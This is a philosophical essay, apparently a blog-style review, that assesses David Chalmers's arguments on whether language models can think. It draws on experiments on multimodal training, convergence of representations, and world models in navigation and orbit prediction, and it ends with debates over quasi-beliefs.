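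Chalmers concedes that the text-only model in this comparison still has an indirect sort of sensory grounding, since its training text includes a great deal of sensory information. So he disputes only that such information has to arrive through something like a sense, not that it is useful.

Chalmers draws an analogy with Mary, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she gains a new experience and a new concept. Chalmers asks whether she can now answer any question that she couldn't before. An ordinary human might, because experience makes some hard questions easy, but an ideal reasoner might at best answer the old questions faster.

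But an ideal reasoner would not need diagrams or good notation either, and both improve real thinking a great deal. The argument depends on how powerful a reasoner must be to count as "powerful enough".

People who have been blind from birth are the nearest real cases to Mary. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes studies in which blind people's judgements of colour similarity often correlate well with those of sighted people. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted participants agreed about which kinds of object tend to have a consistent colour, but blind participants agreed less about what the colour was. Some said that polar bears are black to absorb heat. They evidently learned a lot from language about how colour works but less about which colours particular things have, though they also had other senses to help them.

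### Later tests on text tasks

Researchers have since made matched comparisons on models much smaller than the leading ones. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text and gave some of them as many as 75 billion additional tokens of multimodal data. The average score on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed. *More Than Seeing* (2026) likewise found that models trained with and without visual content had very similar averages on 15 text benchmarks, though those trained with it did better on coding, commonsense and general understanding. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), images barely affected performance on text, while text improved image generation. These results favour Chalmers, because if senses gave thinking a large general boost, it should have shown up in the averages.

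Spatial reasoning is the exception. When Wu and colleagues tested their models on mazes and maps described only in words, the models trained on images did better. The gap widened with model size, up to the largest models tested, which had 3 billion active parameters. This trend runs against Chalmers's expectation that the format will matter less as models become more powerful. But the multimodal models had also received more data, so he can attribute their advantage to the extra information.

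In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) came closer to the comparison Chalmers proposed. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. A model received either the program or the finished picture and had to count the shapes of each kind. The program contains all the information needed to produce the picture.

Multimodal models from two families, Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral, did far better with the picture than with the program. Given the program, they did no better than the text-only models they were built on, which supports Chalmers's claim that learning from images adds little on text tasks. But the gap between picture and program undermines his reason for the claim, because a model that could translate easily between formats would have done well with the program too. He could reply that these models, with at most 72 billion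 parameters, are not powerful enough.

Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of a smaller Qwen model to reproduce, from the program alone, the internal states that the original formed when shown the picture. The training included no counting questions or answers. Afterwards the copy usually counted better from text, even in scenes with more shapes than it had trained on. Visual processing can therefore help with a task even when the text already contains all the information needed, though ordinary multimodal training had not produced this benefit.

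Other models show signs of the benefit. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), removing a direction linked to vision from models' internal states made them worse at spatial tasks in text but not at logical ones. These models rely on something shaped by images when they reason about space in words, but a model trained only on text might solve the same tasks in another way.

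### Knowledge of sensory things

Questions about the senses are a harder test for a text-only model, even when they are asked in words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words the way human volunteers had. The models rated, among other things, how exciting each word is and how much people experience what it refers to by smell or through movements of the torso.

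Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another on each question. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory questions, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on bodily action. An ideal Mary could answer such questions from her reading, so the result shows how far these models were from ideal.

All six of the successes on the senses and action came from GPT-4, which was trained on images. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was also largest on questions closely linked to vision, and Gemini's improvement over PaLM showed a similar but weaker pattern. The newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways, so training on images may not explain these improvements. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4.

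### Do text and image models converge?

There is better evidence now than in 2023 for Chalmers's claim that the two kinds of model have similar internal spaces. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, whatever kind of data they learn from. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that separately trained vision and language models share distinctions of meaning that also match human judgements.

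*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identified, for each word, the direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation. Taking a word's direction from a text-only model, rotating it and adding it to a vision–language model's representation of part of an image changed the object that the model reported there. Unlike the earlier studies of colour and direction, this experiment involved models that had learned from images, and it showed that the shared structure affects what they do.

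The match is only partial, however. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a vision model may pair a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Better language models and richer captions did not remove this difference, and the reported trend towards closer alignment weakened in newer models.

The training method may be part of the problem. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) used a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict internal representations instead of the next word. LeCun has long promoted this approach. Trained only on text, such a model reached the same alignment with vision with 21.6 million samples that next-word prediction reached with 900 million. The result supports Chalmers's view that text contains the information,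 and LeCun's view that predicting the next word is not a good way to extract it.

### Skill and the body

An older criticism of AI concerns skill more than sight. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher influenced by Martin Heidegger, and Alison Adam, who wrote a feminist critique of AI, both stressed that people have know-how through their bodies that disembodied programs lack. Chalmers agrees that text-only models lack this know-how. But he thinks that in neural networks, knowing facts about action is only a short step from knowing how to act, because brief further training can adapt a text model's representations to control a body. He suggests that the text these models are trained on may supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought skill required.

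He cites no experiment for this claim. The compass test supports it somewhat, since GPT-3 extended a few examples to new directions, but naming a direction is much easier than moving in it. The word ratings are evidence against it, because the models did worst on bodily action. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. But a model could misjudge how much "swing" involves the torso and still quickly learn to move a robot arm.

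Robots don't settle the question either. Systems such as RT-2, which Xu and colleagues mention as a promising direction, combine vision, language and action, so their success does not show how much training on text contributed. A proper test would compare a text-trained model with an untrained one of the same design after giving both the same brief robot training.

### A puzzle about image files

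Chalmers closes the address with a problem that he does not solve. Text-only and multimodal models both take in and put out strings of binary numbers. If someone converts an image file into text, a powerful text-only model might process it about as well as a multimodal model processes the original. Yet it is natural to think that only the multimodal model could have a full concept of red. In people, the brain handles sight and language in completely different ways, which would explain such a difference. In models, the difference in processing looks too slight to explain it. He lists three possible answers:

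1. Neither kind of model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts.
2. Both kinds can, and a text-only model has them at least when it processes suitable text versions of image files.
3. Only multimodal models have them, because text and images play different roles inside these systems.

He tentatively leans towards the second, because processing a text version of an image so well might count as a sort of sensing.

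The Mary thought experiment makes the second answer hard to accept. In her room, Mary could read the colour values of every point in a photograph of a rose, and few people would say that this taught her what red looks like. Chalmers can reply that Mary reads and sees with different parts of her brain, while a model may handle both inputs in much the same way. But in the shape-counting experiment, the same model did well with a picture and badly with the code that draws it, which suggests that today's models handle the two differently. This evidence is indirect, because drawing commands are not quite an image file in text form. It favours the third answer for current models, if any of them have sensory concepts at all. A model that did equally well with both formats would strengthen the case for the second answer.

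## Whether predicting text can produce thought

Even if thought doesn't need senses, a language model's training must still be able to produce it, and that training consists mostly of predicting text. Chalmers argued in his lecture on 6 January 2023 that prediction could be enough. The argument appears in his slides but not in the published address.

### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model is trained only on the form of language, the strings of words, and not on what speakers use those words to convey. Chalmers quotes their claim that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

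Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has no useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

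But the octopus has read only two people's messages, while a language model has read many accounts of bears. Today's models can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can say that the advice still involves no understanding, but then the octopus's failure in the story no longer supports their argument.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", saying that they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Chalmers understands this to mean that the systems are mere mimics, which model text rather than the world.

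### Text as evidence

Chalmers agrees that text doesn't entail its own meaning, since many interpretations could fit the same strings. But he points out that our experiences don't entail an external world either, and we still have good reason to believe in one because it explains them. Hypotheses about the world and about what words mean can explain text in the same way.

Chalmers uses the New York subway as an example. Suppose a language model trains on a huge number of questions like "How do I get from 8th St/NYU to City Hall?" with answers like "Three stops downtown on the N, R or W line". With hundreds of stations, there are far too many journeys to memorize easily. Representing the stations in order along their lines and counting the stops is more efficient, and a model that did this could also answer questions it had never seen. Chalmers distinguishes between a world model and a meaning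 model, both of which the language model could infer. The world model specifies that certain things exist and stand in certain relations. The meaning model links words to that structure, so that "City Hall" denotes one of the things in it.

Both are structural, and nothing in the layout alone makes it a layout of train lines rather than water pipes. Text about tickets and platforms would rule out some alternatives, but Chalmers admits that others may remain. The connection to this particular subway would then have to come from the history of the words, as with the borrowed names discussed earlier.

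Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, ran a similar test in a simulated city. Language models used descriptions of where places lie relative to one another to infer relations they had not seen, and their internal states partly matched the city's layout. They also learned which roads connect from descriptions of journeys, and planned new routes. The models had presumably been trained on many earlier uses of words like "north", so the results are stronger evidence that they can build a map from text than that they can learn meaning from nothing.

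Chalmers's other evidence is that models can learn to translate well between two human languages from a lot of text in each, without any sentences paired with their translations. He gives no figures. A program might do this by matching patterns in which words appear together, since the words for bread and butter turn up together in French as they do in English. Chalmers notes that the method is fallible and relies on contingent facts about the languages.

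Someone who knows English could use such a match to learn French, but Harnad's dictionary learner would only gain a second set of symbols. So translation is good evidence that texts in different languages share a rich structure, but weaker evidence that grasping this structure amounts to grasping the meaning.

### The argument from prediction

The main argument takes up a single slide. In steps, it runs:

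1. Training pushes a language model to make fewer errors in predicting text.
2. An algorithm that truly minimized those errors, subject to constraints, would plausibly need deep models of the world and genuine thought and understanding.
3. So if training reduces the errors far enough, it should lead to world models, thought and understanding.

This goes beyond the "mindless path" of 2020, which led only to general intelligence. Chalmers doesn't specify the constraints, but a limit on size must be one of them. Without it, a giant table like the one in Maudlin's objection would minimize the errors without any thought.

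Chalmers answers the objection that language models merely parrot text by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that see, plan and, in the case of humans, do mathematics. Likewise, training that rewards only prediction may produce a system that models the world in order to predict. The comparison shows that we can't infer what a system does from what its training rewarded, but it doesn't show that training produces world models, because evolution also produces simple shortcuts. For example, a newly hatched duckling will follow almost any large moving thing, which is usually its mother.

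Chalmers lists three ways to resist the argument:

- No algorithm that a neural network can run supports thought.
- Algorithms that don't think predict text as well as those that do, or better.
- Optimization methods can't find the best algorithms.

Chalmers said at the start of the lecture that he would not argue that AI is possible, and he set aside general objections such as John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. So his argument can persuade only people who already accept that some neural network could think.

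The other two replies are partly empirical, since training might produce a set of shortcuts that predicts well enough. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts in small artificial worlds, where they know the correct world model.

### The map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, like board games. By its definition, a model has recovered such a world if it can generate all the sequences the rules allow and no others. The paper proves that this happens exactly when the model's possible next moves are the legal ones at every point. For very simple worlds, this result is close to Chalmers's second step, but it concerns only the model's output, so a big enough lookup table would also meet the definition.

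The theorem requires perfect prediction, and near-perfect prediction guarantees much less. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A model with a coherent map should also allow the same continuations for any two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination. But on a test of this, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10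 and the random-walk model 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes included streets running in impossible directions.

Detours exposed the weakness further. Without them, 99% of the shortest-route model's trips were valid. That fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 51% of its trips still valid when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

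They also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treats two sets of clues alike when both allow the same seating arrangements.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and reached a much more favourable verdict. They found a distinct internal pattern for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the model's internal state at least 90% of the time. The model also had a kind of compass pointing towards the destination.

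To test whether the model uses this map, the researchers changed its internal position to another intersection, one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that reaches the goal from there. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the model losing track of its position. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and late in a long trip, far from the goal, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong one can override it. When they strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The model's score on the test of matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still far from perfect.

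So a model can have a good map and still produce routes that suggest a terrible one. That explanation doesn't apply to the shortest-route model, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. The model was excellent at predicting the routes it had trained on but had learned little of the map. This supports Chalmers's critics, since it shows that training can produce very good predictions without a world model. But the model trained on more varied routes had to learn the streets, and human writing is far more varied than a list of shortest routes.

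The training method matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a transformer trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary one of the same size, both trained on random walks. They could predict which intersection a street leads to with 94.8% accuracy from the internal states of the model with the extra task, and with 81.9% accuracy from those of the ordinary model. Ordinary text prediction may therefore be a poor way to find the best algorithms, even if it can find decent ones.

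### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a law of gravity that also explains much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits also learns such a law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences until its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Then they trained it further on a sample of gravitational forces and had it predict forces in new cases. The formula that best fit its predictions made no physical sense and differed for each sample of solar systems. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

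Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the 2025 study represented positions. That study split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which positions are near each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise in training. Their model's internal states encoded the forces almost exactly when it was given only the last two positions, but encoded the shape of the ellipse when it was given 100.

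The model that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because it was less sensitive to noise. This is the most direct evidence for the reply that shallower algorithms can do as well as deeper ones. But an ellipse is also a model of the world, though a less general one, and the data contained only orbits. Modeling gravity would be more useful to a system that also had to predict text about tides, falling apples and rockets.

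These experiments test only the part of Chalmers's conclusion that concerns world models. A car's navigation system contains a map and uses it to plan routes, but few people would say that it thinks. In the lecture, Chalmers set a low standard for thinking, the ability to judge that something is so, but the slides contain no argument that a system with a good enough world model makes judgements. That inference is somewhat plausible for a model that can discuss its map, answer objections and correct itself. Even so, someone can accept everything Beckmann and colleagues found and still deny that their taxi model thinks.

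### The models of 2023 and since

Chalmers concluded only that language models could think in principle. Apart from their lack of senses and bodies, he saw four limitations in the models of January 2023: many glitches in reasoning, no recurrence or genuine memory, no internally driven thought, and no stable goals or unified agency. He thought these might be good reasons to deny that those models could think, though he also thought the models might be borderline cases, as fish might be. He expected many of the limitations to disappear within a decade or two.

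Several have shrunk much faster. Chalmers's high rating of AI philosophy in June 2026 suggests that the glitches in reasoning, at least, have become much less serious. Recurrence means a system feeds its results back into its own processing. For each token, information still passes through the network's layers in one direction, but reasoning models write out long intermediate steps and read them back, which creates a loop through text.

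Memory has improved less, and Hassabis still counted it among the gaps in January 2026. Agents can now work on a task for a long time, but someone usually has to give them the task, so their thought is only partly self-directed. Much of the current dispute about their minds is over whether they have stable goals.

In the New York debate of March 2023, Chalmers distinguished two senses of understanding. To *b-understand* is to behave as if one understands, and to *e-understand* is to experience as if one does. He said that current models may b-understand but not e-understand, and that at some point the further question of whether they *really* understand becomes a question about words. His answer to whether they understand was "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

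This division creates a problem for the argument he had given eleven weeks earlier. If "understanding" means b-understanding, the second step is almost trivial, since a perfect predictor of human text would write as if it understood. If it means e-understanding, nothing in the argument supports the step. The step is interesting only if "understanding" means something in between, such as reasoning with an accurate model of the world, which neither of Chalmers's terms covers.

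Chalmers has since become less confident that language models lack conscious experience. Wise reports in *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* that Chalmers put the chance that a language model is conscious at under 10% in 2023, and that he now considers it significantly higher but won't give a number.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers's 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* offers a way to describe what models do without settling whether they have minds. It draws on interpretivism, the view that a system believes something if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it does. Most philosophers reject this view, but Chalmers uses its definition of belief to define *quasi-belief* instead. A system has a quasi-belief if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p", where p is any claim, and quasi-desires work the same way. If a model quasi-desires to help and quasi-believes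 that a certain answer would help, we can expect it to give that answer, whatever is going on inside it.

He had taken a similar approach earlier that year in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes "generalized" attitudes, a broader category than belief and desire, partly to avoid debates about whether AI systems have minds. The announcement of a May 2026 lecture by Chalmers describes the models as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

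Chalmers admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. Behaviour alone is also enough for a system to have them, so a model can have quasi-beliefs even if the argument from prediction fails.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this caution is unnecessary. They credit ChatGPT with real understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and reason that a system must understand the questions it answers, believe the things it knows, and so on. They also deny that looking inside the network can reveal its mental states, which would make the taxi studies irrelevant. But a sceptic would dispute that ChatGPT really answers questions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless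 and have meaning only within a kind of make-believe. On this view, ChatGPT "answers" questions only as a character in a story does.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws on theories of belief to reach a conclusion similar to Cappelen and Dever's. It argues that every viable theory that ties belief to interpretability, or to dispositions to act, implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. *Deflating Deflationism* takes a middle position. It allows us to ascribe undemanding states such as knowledge and belief to language models, but is more cautious about states like consciousness.

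Goldstein and Levinstein are less certain. They think that models have internal representations of the world, but that belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act. The way models play games suggests they can make the rich plans this would require, but Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that "the data is not decisive". Their standard fits the evidence on world models better than Cappelen and Dever's does, since a model can have a good internal map without being able to act on it reliably.

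In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects to the "quasi" approach. He finds the term useful but says it postpones the important question of whether the beliefs are real. He also argues that because a single prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs, they are better described as predictions about the context than as psychological states.

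Chalmers answers worries about instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour. This answer works better for facts than for values. A model playing a villain who lies about the capital of France still has to keep track of the right answer, just as an actor does. But if a model's apparent kindness disappears as soon as a user asks for cruelty, the kindness may belong to a character the model was playing rather than to the model itself.
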